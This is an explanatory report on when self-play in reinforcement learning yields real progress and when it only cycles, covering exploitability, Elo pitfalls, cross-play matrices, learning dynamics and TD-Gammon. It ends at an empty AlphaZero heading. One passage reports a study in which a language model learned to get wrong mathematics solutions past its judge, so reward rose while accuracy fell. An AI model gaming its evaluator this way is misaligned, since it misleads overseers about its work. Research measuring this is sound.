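# When self-play produces real progress and when it only cycles through strategies

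## What self-play is and how progress in it is measured

Self-play trains an AI system against copies or earlier versions of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the domains where systems trained this way have surpassed human expertise. Developers do not have to find good opponents for the system, because its opponents improve as it does.

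Self-play does not always make a player stronger. Long runs of it have produced very strong programs in chess and Go, but in rock-paper-scissors each version can beat the one before it forever without any overall improvement. The difference also matters outside games, for instance in debate, a scheme that trains AI systems to argue against each other in front of a judge.

### The loop

The thing that learns is an agent, usually a neural network whose numerical weights determine how it plays. In its simplest form, self-play repeats four steps:

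1. Freeze a copy of the current agent to serve as the opponent.
2. Let the agent play many games against the copy and record the moves and results.
3. Update the agent's weights so that it does better against the copy.
4. Replace the old opponent with a copy of the updated agent, and start again.

Developers save versions of the agent, called checkpoints, at intervals. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the update step as a black box that takes an agent and an opponent and returns a new agent that scores better against that opponent, if it can find one. The box might contain reinforcement learning or an evolutionary algorithm. Zhang and colleagues describe a more general version, in which the opponents come from a population of agents, past or present, and a separate rule sets how often the learner plays each one.

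Training against a copy of itself gives an agent a closely matched opponent even as it improves, so the games remain informative. An agent that already wins nearly every game against a weak opponent learns almost nothing from more games, because small changes to its play hardly alter the results.

### Payoffs, best responses and exploitability

The simplest setting is the symmetric zero-sum game for two players. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Symmetric means that both players choose from the same strategies and that it makes no difference who sits where. (Chess fits if the players draw lots for colours and a "strategy" covers both.) Write f(a, b) for the average payoff to a player who uses strategy a against an opponent who uses b. Then

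f(a, b) = −f(b, a).

Setting b equal to a gives f(a, a) = −f(a, a), so f(a, a) = 0. An agent therefore has a 50% win rate against its own copy, counting each draw as half a win. This is true at any skill level, so an agent's win rate against itself cannot measure progress.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
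|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A pure strategy, such as "always rock" in rock-paper-scissors, fixes what a player does. A mixed strategy chooses among pure strategies at random, with a set probability for each. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent. The value of a game is what each side gets when both play perfectly, and the exploitability of a strategy is how much more than that value a best-responding opponent wins against it. In a symmetric zero-sum game the value is 0, so exploitability is the most that any opponent can win against the strategy.

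Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, for an average score of r − s. Always playing scissors averages p − r, and always playing rock averages s − p. The player's exploitability is the largest of these three numbers. We can ignore mixed replies because their scores are weighted averages of the same three numbers, so they can't exceed the largest.

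| Strategy (r, p, s) | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three differences always add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and some reply wins on average. Equal weights are therefore the only unexploitable strategy. Two players who both use them are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. However, a player using equal weights wins only as often as they lose against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every game.

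When the two roles are unequal, the measure has to account for the value of the game. In Four in a Row the first player can force a win, so it would be odd to count the second player's loss to a perfect opponent as a flaw. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures how far a strategy's worst-case result in each role falls short of the game's value for that role. A second player in Four in a Row who loses only to perfect play has a shortfall of zero. The sum of the two roles' shortfalls is called NashConv, and half of it is the exploitability. The values of the two roles are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the sum. Exploitability can therefore be computed without knowing either value, by having a best responder play each seat in turn against the strategy and averaging what it wins.

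### Four meanings of progress

A claim that an agent has "improved" through self-play can mean at least four things:

1. It beats its latest predecessor.
2. It beats all its predecessors.
3. It has lower exploitability than before.
4. It does better by an outside standard, a measure of quality that does not depend on the opponents, such as the share of mathematics problems it answers correctly.

The self-play loop directly pursues only the win over the latest predecessor. Whether anything else follows depends on the game. A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In such a game, beating the latest predecessor at every step does mean beating all of them. Rock-paper-scissors instead contains a strategic cycle, a set of strategies in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. (Games in general mix the two: a theorem taken up in the next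 section splits them into a transitive and a cyclic part.)

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent could start by always playing rock, switch to always paper, then to always scissors, and return to always rock on its third update. Each new strategy beats the one before it in every game, but always scissors loses to the original always rock, and exploitability stays at 1 throughout. If the run had stopped at always paper, the agent would have beaten every predecessor it had, and its exploitability would still have been 1.

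Exploitability can also fall while head-to-head results get worse. Suppose an agent switches from always playing paper to playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Its exploitability drops from 1 to 0.25, but it loses to its predecessor by an average of 0.25 a game because paper beats rock. A developer who kept only versions that beat the previous one would discard this improvement.

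Researchers in competitive co-evolution, where two populations of simulated creatures or robots evolve against each other, ran into the same problem decades ago. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) defines their terms: local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents. Local and historical progress correspond to the first two items above. Global progress resembles lower exploitability, but the study measures it by average results, while exploitability depends only on the worst case. Since no agent can play all possible opponents, researchers estimate global progress by testing an agent against opponents from independent runs, which it has never met, or from later generations of its own run.

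Historical progress does not guarantee global progress. *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, by Miconi and Channon, describes a predator-and-prey experiment by Nolfi and Floreano with two kinds of run. In the first, individuals faced only the latest opposing champion. In the second, they also faced earlier champions, and they became distinctly better at beating their own ancestors. But they had practised only against opponents from their own history, and individuals from the first kind of run sometimes defeated them.

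Success in training can keep increasing while performance on an outside standard gets worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions and supplying the reward. They had the correct answers but kept them out of training. In their baseline, where the model simply wrote solutions for the judge, the share of correct answers peaked at about 73% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The model was learning to get wrong solutions past the judge. Without the answer key, the rising reward would have looked like progress. (The baseline had no opponent; this report discusses the debate version later.) Rock-paper-scissors has no equivalent of an answer key, so the results of play are the only thing to measure.

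### Elo ratings

Most reports of self-play compress the results into a rating curve. The usual scale is Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player i has a single number r_i, and the predicted probability that i beats j is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

A player's expected win rate, p, depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A lead of 50 points means an expected win rate of about 57%, and a lead of 100 points about 64%. After each game, the player's rating changes by K × (result − p), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is typically 16 or 32. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A surprising win therefore changes the ratings more than an expected one.

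Strategic cycles contradict the Elo formula's assumption that strength is one quantity. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so Elo predicts even odds for each pairing, although one side always wins. They also found a cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo (V, after the value network it used) beat another (P, after its policy network) in 70% of games. P beat an older program called Zen every time, and Zen beat V in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to these three and five other programs wrongly made P the favourite against V and V the favourite against Zen.

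Cycles also make ratings depend on who plays whom. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that once results depart from Elo's additive pattern, different match schedules lead to different final ratings, however many games the players play. If the schedule is a chain, in which each player meets only its neighbours, the rating gaps add up along it. For example, in a softened rock-paper-scissors, each strategy might beat the one before it 64% of the time. If a self-play agent goes once round this cycle and each checkpoint plays only its predecessor, the rating rises by 100 points a step. The fourth checkpoint is identical to the first but rated 300 points higher, which implies that it should beat the first 85% of the time.

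Elo can rank players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives the example of a player A who narrowly beats both B and C, while B easily beats C. If A wins 55% of its games against each of them and B wins 95% against C, B wins more games in total and gets a higher rating than A, even though A beats B more often than not.

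Ratings of current language models have the same problem. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) rated 39 models over ten games with the closely related Bradley–Terry model. In their first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were nearly level at 247 and 243 points. Head to head, Opus 5 won at every combinatorial board game except chess, while Sol won at poker (118 to 82) and at bargaining. Ratings also depended on the schedule. In a simulation that removed each model and re-entered it with more of its games against close rivals, the top three models finished 61 to 71 points below their live leaderboard ratings.

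Elo is still a good summary when a single strength value per player explains most results, and a large gap over many varied opponents is some evidence of a real difference in strength. But a rising Elo curve on its own is weak evidence of progress, particularly if the only opponents were recent checkpoints.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix can reveal cycling because it keeps the individual results between all pairs of training checkpoints. Rows and columns list the checkpoints from oldest to newest, and each cell gives the row player's win rate. The diagonal, where each checkpoint plays itself, is 50% by construction. In a symmetric game, cells mirrored across the diagonal add up to 100%, so half the table is enough. The cells below the diagonal show newer agents against older ones. If every checkpoint beats all its predecessors, all of these cells are above 50%. In a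 cycling run, the cells just below the diagonal are still above 50%, because each checkpoint beats its immediate predecessor. Further down and to the left, however, there are patches below 50% where new agents lose to old ones.

A typical matrix shows progress with some reversals. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained agents to play simulated badminton and tested checkpoints against 30 opponents saved at regular intervals, with 200 rallies per cell. Later checkpoints mostly beat earlier ones, but in some patches of the matrix they did not. With 200 rallies, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, and among hundreds of cells roughly one in twenty will fall outside that range by chance. A block of neighbouring cells that all dip together is therefore much better evidence of a cycle than a single low cell.

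Miconi and Channon used such tables to find when evolving creatures lost an ability. They looked for a newer champion that failed against an opponent its ancestor could beat, then checked whether the loss was brief or lasting. For a run of 500 generations, they sampled only every tenth champion, which cut the number of matches by a factor of 100 and kept the long-term pattern visible.

A cross-play matrix cannot show how an agent would do against an opponent that is missing from it. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that if rock and paper are the only strategies anyone has tried, paper looks simply better, and the results give no sign that scissors would beat it. So an agent that beats all its predecessors may still be highly exploitable.

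### Looking for the missing opponent

In large games, an exact best response can't be computed because that requires going through the entire tree of possible play. Timbers and colleagues proposed training an approximate one instead. They freeze the agent under test, so that it becomes a fixed part of the environment, and use reinforcement learning and search to find an opponent that beats it.

They also showed why ordinary matches are a poor substitute for measuring how much a best response could win. In Leduc poker, a version of poker small enough for exact calculation, an agent trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method lost 0.72 chips a game to a strong, nearly unexploitable strategy. A best response to the agent would have won about 2.39 chips a game, slightly more than a best response to a player who acts at random.

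In games like chess, which have no luck or hidden information, a strong program that one very clever line of play can defeat is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training the opponent needed before it began to win, which distinguishes the two programs.

A trained opponent gives only a lower limit on exploitability. Its wins reveal real weaknesses, but a better search might succeed where it fails. The learned opponent took 93% of the available winnings against the Leduc agent, but only 69% in a much larger poker game against a player that simply called every bet.

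## Rock-paper-scissors and the disc game: why simple self-play goes round

Self-play in rock-paper-scissors cycles even when every update is perfect, meaning that each new agent is an exact best response to its predecessor. An agent that starts at always rock returns to it after three updates. A better starting point doesn't help. The mix of half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors has an exploitability of only 0.25, but its best response is always paper, so the first update raises exploitability to 1 and the cycle begins from there. The loop can leave even the equal mix, because every strategy earns 0 against it. Every strategy is therefore a best response, and the next agent may play always rock.

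Some pure strategy is always among the best responses to a fixed opponent, but the only unexploitable strategy in this game is mixed. This leaves open whether the cycle comes only from jumping all the way to the best response. Neural networks change a little at a time, so perhaps they would drift towards the balanced mix instead.

### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use a game called the disc game to show what happens to agents that can change gradually. An agent is a point v = (v₁, v₂) in a disc centred on the origin, and its payoff against another agent w is

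f(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

Swapping the agents flips the sign of the payoff, so the game is symmetric and zero-sum. The payoff is the product of the two agents' distances from the centre, multiplied by the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent at the centre therefore ties with everyone. Any other agent beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. Three agents spaced evenly on a circle around the centre play rock-paper-scissors, and their wins get bigger as the circle grows.

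On a disc of radius 1, an agent's exploitability is its distance from the centre. The best response to an agent is on the rim, a quarter turn clockwise from it. A best-response loop therefore moves round the rim in quarter turns and returns to its starting point after four updates. Each agent beats its predecessor by 1, ties with the agent two updates back and loses by 1 to the agent three updates back.

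Now let the agent take small steps instead. Against a frozen copy of itself, its payoff rises fastest in the direction (v₂, −v₁), which is at a right angle to the line from the centre. A step of size h gives

new v = (v₁ + hv₂, v₂ − hv₁).

Squaring and adding the two coordinates shows that the update multiplies the squared distance from the centre by exactly 1 + h². The new agent beats the old one by h times the old squared distance, but it is also more exploitable. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but never reverse it. With h = 0.1, the agent completes a lap in about 63 updates and ends 37% further from the centre. With h = 0.01, a lap takes about 628 updates and the agent ends 3% further out.

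Researchers usually study the same equations as a game between two players, one choosing a number x to raise the payoff xy and the other choosing y to lower it. If both take gradient steps of size h at the same time, x becomes x + hy and y becomes y − hx, and the pair spirals away from the equilibrium at (0, 0). *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) extends this to games in which x and y are lists of numbers and the payoff is a weighted sum of their products, where simultaneous steps diverge at every fixed step size. If the second player instead responds to the first player's new x, the pair stays bounded for any h below 2, as *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) shows for the game xy, but it still never reaches the equilibrium.

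### Splitting a game into a transitive and a cyclic part

Few real games are as purely cyclic as the disc game. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. They call a game transitive if each agent v has a rating R(v) and its payoff against any agent w is exactly R(v) − R(w), which is stricter than the usual definition. A game is cyclic if every agent's payoff averages zero over all opponents. The disc game is cyclic because every opponent has a counterpart on the opposite side of the disc, and an agent's payoffs against the two cancel.

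Finding the two parts is simple. Let R(v) be v's average payoff against all agents, and subtract R(v) − R(w) from every payoff. What remains averages zero for each agent, so it is cyclic. (The ratings themselves average zero, since every win is someone else's loss.)

In a purely transitive game, the opponent's rating is constant during training, so an agent that improves against one opponent improves equally against all of them. Self-play works in these games, and it can also work in mixed games if the cyclic part is small enough. Take three agents A, B and C with ratings 1, 0 and −1, and add a cyclic term k that favours A over B, B over C and C over A. Then A beats B by 1 + k, B beats C by 1 + k, and A's payoff against C is 2 − k.

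| k | A against B | B against C | A against C | Best-response loop starting from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | C, A, then stays at A |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | C, B, A, then stays at A |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | −1 | C, B, A, C, B, A, and so on |

A strategic cycle appears exactly when k exceeds 2. When k is below 2, the cyclic term changes the winning margins and can add steps, but self-play still ends at the best agent. When k is above 2, self-play never settles, even though A still has the highest rating, with an average payoff of 1 over the three agents whatever the value of k.

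The ratings are also a poor guide to good play when the agents form a cycle. For k = 3, the unexploitable mix plays A and C 4/9 of the time each and B 1/9 of the time. C has the lowest rating of the three, but it is the only agent that beats A.

Ratings also depend on which agents are in the pool. With one copy each of rock, paper and scissors, all three ratings are 0. Adding a second copy of scissors raises rock's average payoff to 0.25 and lowers paper's to −0.25, even though it adds no new strategy. The split into transitive and cyclic parts therefore depends on the population of agents as well as the game.

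### Learning rules that never settle

The same circling appears in standard algorithms for learning mixed strategies. One of the most common, multiplicative weights, updates the probability of each pure strategy every round by multiplying it by e^(h × score), where the score is that strategy's expected payoff against the opponent's current mix. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

When a rock-paper-scissors agent plays a copy of itself with probabilities r, p and s, its three moves score s − p, r − s and p − r on average. If the agent learns in infinitely small steps, each probability grows or shrinks at a percentage rate equal to its move's score. The percentage rate of change of the product r × p × s is the sum of these three rates, which is zero, so the product never changes. It is 1/27 at the equilibrium, where the probabilities are equal, and smaller everywhere else. An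 agent that starts at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) therefore circles the equilibrium forever, staying on the curve where the product is 1/32.

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017), Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved a general version for a family of continuous-time rules that includes this one. In these rules, each player totals what every pure strategy would have earned so far and chooses the mix that maximises its total minus a penalty, which usually favours even mixes. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every pure strategy, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The proof uses a quantity that stays constant during the run, like the product above, and the fact that the rule preserves volume in the space of payoff differences. The result then follows from a classical theorem by Poincaré.

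Strategies that no equilibrium uses die out, and play keeps cycling among the rest. Play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure. In the example with A, B and C, these rules therefore converge to A when k is below 2 and cycle when k is 3.

With finite steps the result is worse, as in the disc game. In rock-paper-scissors, the three multipliers cancel when the weights are multiplied together, because the scores add up to zero. But whenever the weights are unequal, rescaling divides them by a sum slightly greater than 1, so their product shrinks every round. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that multiplicative weights moves away from any equilibrium that uses every strategy and towards the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero. Decreasing the step size over time does not prevent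 this.

In *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, Cheung and Piliouras (2020) showed that, under mild conditions on the game, the drift can take both players from starting points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium to using one pure strategy each almost exclusively. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who start out choosing the three moves almost equally often can each get stuck on a single move for a long stretch, switch away, and later get stuck again, infinitely often.

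### Averaging over the whole run

The standard remedy for cycling is to keep all past strategies instead of only the latest one. George Brown proposed the oldest method of this kind, fictitious play, in 1951. In every round, each player chooses a best response to the mixture of everything the opponent has played so far. The method outputs each player's average strategy, which is the mixture of all that player's own past choices.

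Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact sequence in rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and break ties in the same order. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on through the odd numbers. The runs get longer because each new round is a smaller share of the history, so it takes more rounds to change the best response. Wang's formulas give these results at the end of a run of scissors:

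| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average strategy | Exploitability of the latest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 | 1 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 | 1 |

The players never stop cycling, but the average strategy gets steadily closer to equal weights.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this works in every two-player zero-sum game: the average strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria. In some games with many equilibria, the averages never settle on a single one, however the players break ties, as Moon (2026) proved in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*. Exploitability still approaches zero, since all equilibria of a zero-sum game are equally unexploitable. In games that are not zero-sum, fictitious play can fail to converge to an equilibrium, as Lloyd Shapley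 showed with an example in 1963.

### The no-regret argument

A second argument gives the same result for many learning rules at once. A player's regret is the difference between what the best single strategy in hindsight would have earned per round and what the player earned. A rule is "no-regret" if this difference goes to zero or below as the rounds go on, whatever the opponent does.

In self-play on a symmetric game, an agent's average regret equals the exploitability of its average strategy. The agent's payoff against its own copy is 0 in every round, so its average regret is what the best fixed strategy would have earned per round against the sequence of strategies it played. An opponent of the average strategy faces a strategy drawn at random from that same sequence, so the most it can earn on average is the same amount. If average regret goes to zero, so does the exploitability of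 the average strategy.

For two different players, let V be the first player's average payoff during the run. The best response to the second player's average strategy earns at most V plus the first player's regret. The best response to the first player's average strategy earns at most −V plus the second player's regret. V cancels when these bounds are added, so the two best responses together earn at most the sum of the regrets. The exploitability of the pair is half of what they earn together, so it is at most the average of the two regrets.

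Multiplicative weights has low regret because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If paper would have earned a lot against the sequence of past opponents, the rule would have multiplied its probability many times over, and there is a limit to how often that can happen. For self-play with payoffs between −1 and 1, working this out gives

exploitability of the average strategy ≤ ln(1/m)/(hT) + h/2,

where T is the number of rounds and m is the smallest starting probability. Take the agent that starts at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and run it for 10,000 rounds with h = 0.01. The bound guarantees an average strategy with exploitability below 0.02. The agent's current strategy, meanwhile, can never get below about 0.13, because the product r × p × s only shrinks from its starting value of 1/32.

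The step size h must be chosen carefully because a large h makes the formula's second term large, while a small h makes the first term large. The best h shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and so does the resulting bound. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in 1999 that a player using multiplicative weights approaches at least the value of the game against any opponent. As *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* (2016) notes, this gives another proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem, which says that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value.

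The no-regret bound also depends on payoffs being bounded, as they are when players choose probabilities. In the game with payoff xy, where x and y are unbounded, simultaneous gradient steps spiral outward so fast that their average also diverges.

### How fast the average improves

In rock-paper-scissors, the exploitability of fictitious play's average strategy shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the same rate holds in every zero-sum game. Robinson's proof guaranteed only a much slower rate, t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for players with m and n pure strategies, but experiments long suggested that Karlin was right.

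Researchers disproved the conjecture in stages. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found very slow runs in 2014, but these required an adversary to choose among tied best responses. Wang avoided this problem with a game of ten strategies per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the rate is only t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long phase, then moves to the next, and the payoffs between the copies cancel much of the progress from each phase.

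Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that no universal rate of this kind exists. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the rate is t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. When k = 8, each player has 76 strategies, and cutting exploitability tenfold takes about 100 million times as many rounds, compared with about 100 times as many under Karlin's rate.

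These games were constructed deliberately. Karlin's rate does hold for generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors and some other simple games, under suitable rules for starting and breaking ties. Abernethy and colleagues leave open which properties of a game guarantee that rate. Some of the slowness comes from moving in whole rounds. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reports that exploitability falls in proportion to 1/T in a continuous-time version of fictitious play.

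No-regret rules avoid the worst cases because their bounds hold for every game of a given size. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) reports that after T rounds, the average strategy's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T under ordinary multiplicative weights or gradient steps, and 1/T under the "optimistic" versions described below.

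### Why the last checkpoint can still be bad

All of these guarantees apply to the average strategy, which depends on how often the agent played each strategy but not on their order. The agent's latest strategy could therefore be any of the ones it played, however exploitable. After 900 rounds of fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, the average strategy is almost unexploitable, but the agent has just played scissors 59 times in a row, and an opponent who plays rock would beat that latest strategy every time.

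This matters because developers usually deploy a single checkpoint. Averaging is easy when a strategy is a short list of probabilities, but averaging the weights of several neural networks does not produce a network that mixes their play. To use the average strategy directly, a developer would have to store all the checkpoints, draw one at random before each game and use it for the whole game.

An experiment by Balduzzi and colleagues shows that keeping the earlier agents from a run can improve self-play's results. In their version of Colonel Blotto, two players each divide ten coins among three areas, the higher bid wins each area, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. The experiment compared self-play with three methods that train against a population of agents. Self-play did worst when it was judged by its final agent alone. When it could use every agent from its run, it slightly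 outperformed two of the three population methods. In a second allocation game, keeping the earlier agents narrowed the gap but left self-play in last place.

Training against randomly chosen past checkpoints is a partial substitute. As in fictitious play, the learner responds to roughly the opponent's whole history, but the learner itself is still only the latest response. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) compared several forms of self-play in a simple environment and reported that agents' strategies cycled during training under various versions.

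### Optimistic updates

A small change to the learning rule can make the latest strategy converge as well. An ordinary gradient step responds to where the opponent is now. An optimistic step guesses where the opponent will be next, by assuming that the last change will repeat itself. It replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the game xy, this gives

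new x = x + h(2y − previous y)
new y = y − h(2x − previous x).

The players are moving in a circle, so looking slightly ahead turns each step inward. For small h, the squared distance from equilibrium is now multiplied by about 1 − h² each round, instead of 1 + h². With h = 0.1, ordinary steps leave the players about 12 times as far from equilibrium after 500 rounds as when they started, while optimistic steps bring them to about 8% of the original distance. Self-play in the disc game follows the same equations, so an optimistic agent there spirals into the centre.

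Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, points out that Popov proved in 1980 that optimistic gradient steps converge if the step size is small enough. Popov's proof covers games with a smooth payoff that is concave in one player's choice and convex in the other's. In *Last-Iterate Convergence*, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved that optimistic multiplicative weights converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. Orabona removed the uniqueness condition and extended the result to the same class of games as Popov's.

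Convergence can still take a very long time. Cai and colleagues constructed a family of games with two strategies per player in which one player uses its second strategy with probability about δ at equilibrium. Under optimistic multiplicative weights, the exploitability of the latest strategies can still be above a fixed constant after 1/δ rounds, however small δ is. The rule works from total past payoffs, and the player's first strategy builds up a large lead early in the run. Once the second strategy becomes useful, the player needs many rounds to cancel that lead, while the opponent overshoots the equilibrium.

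Optimistic gradient steps avoid this because past results stop affecting them sooner. Once a strategy's probability reaches 1, any further lead is lost. The exploitability of their latest strategies falls in proportion to 1/√T, with a constant that depends only on the game's size and payoffs. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that rare strategies cause the problem. For games with a single equilibrium that uses every strategy, they proved that the time optimistic multiplicative weights needs can grow exponentially as the smallest equilibrium probability approaches zero.

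These theorems apply to players who adjust probabilities or numbers directly. A neural network's weights affect its play in a much less orderly way, so the conditions on the payoff generally fail, and methods for large games such as Stratego add other stabilising terms. Optimism does not always work in small games either. Cheung and Piliouras found that optimistic multiplicative weights is chaotic in coordination games, where both players receive the same payoff, meaning that small differences between starting points quickly grow into large ones.

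## Backgammon, chess and Go: where self-play climbs

Simple self-play cycles in rock-paper-scissors because every pure strategy loses to another one. Backgammon, chess and Go each have a pure strategy that is safe against every opponent. The players take turns and both see the whole position, so someone with unlimited computing time could work backwards from the end of the game to find a best move in every position, averaging over the dice in backgammon. An agent that always played these moves would have zero exploitability, and no update could improve its results against a copy of itself.

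Imperfect players of these games can still form strategic cycles. An agent that starts from random moves could get caught in a cycle long before it nears perfect play. In practice, agents trained by self-play in these games have mostly kept improving.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro developed the backgammon program TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s. It is a neural network that estimates the expected result from a board position. To move, it scores every position it can legally reach and picks the best. During training, it chose moves this way for both sides.

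The network learned by making its successive estimates agree, a method known as temporal difference learning. Let Y_t be its estimate after t moves. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the change in the network's weights at each move as

α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) × (∇Y_t + λ∇Y_{t−1} + λ²∇Y_{t−2} + …),

where α is a small step size, λ is a number between 0 and 1, and ∇Y_t is the change in weights that raises Y_t fastest. If the estimate of White's chances rises from 50% to 60% after a move, the update raises the estimate for the position before the move, and also those for earlier positions, with less weight the further back they are. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of Y_{t+1}. In the first experiments the network got no other information about good play.

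At the start, the network's weights were random, and games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed enemy pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, the best of these networks was about as strong as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

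Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, such as measures of how well a player is blocking the opponent, and the program became much stronger. Against some of the world's best players, version 1.0 lost by 13 points over 51 games in 1991, version 2.0 by 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 by a single point over 40 games. The program never trained against these players, so the matches are much better evidence of progress than wins over its own checkpoints. TD-Gammon also changed how experts play. For 30 years they had answered certain opening rolls by moving a piece to a valuable but exposed point. TD-Gammon preferred a safer move, and nearly everyone switched to it after it had some success in tournaments.

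### Did backgammon make it easy?

Self-play had a poor reputation at the time because programs that trained against themselves tended to repeat the same kinds of games and then lose to anyone who played differently. Tesauro suggested that dice had protected TD-Gammon from this by forcing it into a wide variety of positions. Dice also help games between random players to finish, so the network gets a result to learn from, and they make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next, which makes it easier to estimate.

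In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) argued that the game, combined with self-play, mattered more than the learning method. They tested this with about the simplest method available. They started with a "champion" network whose 3,980 weights were all zero and added random noise to the weights to make a challenger. The two then played pairs of games with the same dice and the seats reversed. If the challenger won at least three games out of four (later five out of six, then seven out of eight), they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

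After 100,000 rounds of this, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair's best player won about 45%. They also tested players from throughout the run against the champions from rounds 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Results against all three improved almost steadily, which would not happen if the players were only cycling through strategies.

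Their explanation concerns what they call mediocre stable states. Two equally matched learners can both avoid further correction, and so never discover their weaknesses, by keeping the game narrow, for instance by always heading for a draw or taking turns to throw games. Backgammon makes this difficult because it has no draws, the dice keep changing the position, and an early mistake rarely hands the opponent an easy win. When the final champion played itself, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, so almost every position offered something to learn.

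In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) disputed the comparison to his own results. He tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval, and the one closest in design to Pollack and Blair's won nearly 56% of its games. He estimated the difference between the two networks at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, his best network won 41% of its games, and its weights had stayed so small that it could only add up the separate features of a position. It could not learn, for example, that holding a certain point is useful early in the game and a burden later.

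So the learning method clearly affected how strong the players became. But Tesauro agreed that it was surprising for random mutation to work at all, and the features of backgammon may well explain why it did. Pollack and Blair did not test their method on a similar game without those features, so this part of their argument remains a conjecture.

### AlphaZero: search, then copy the search

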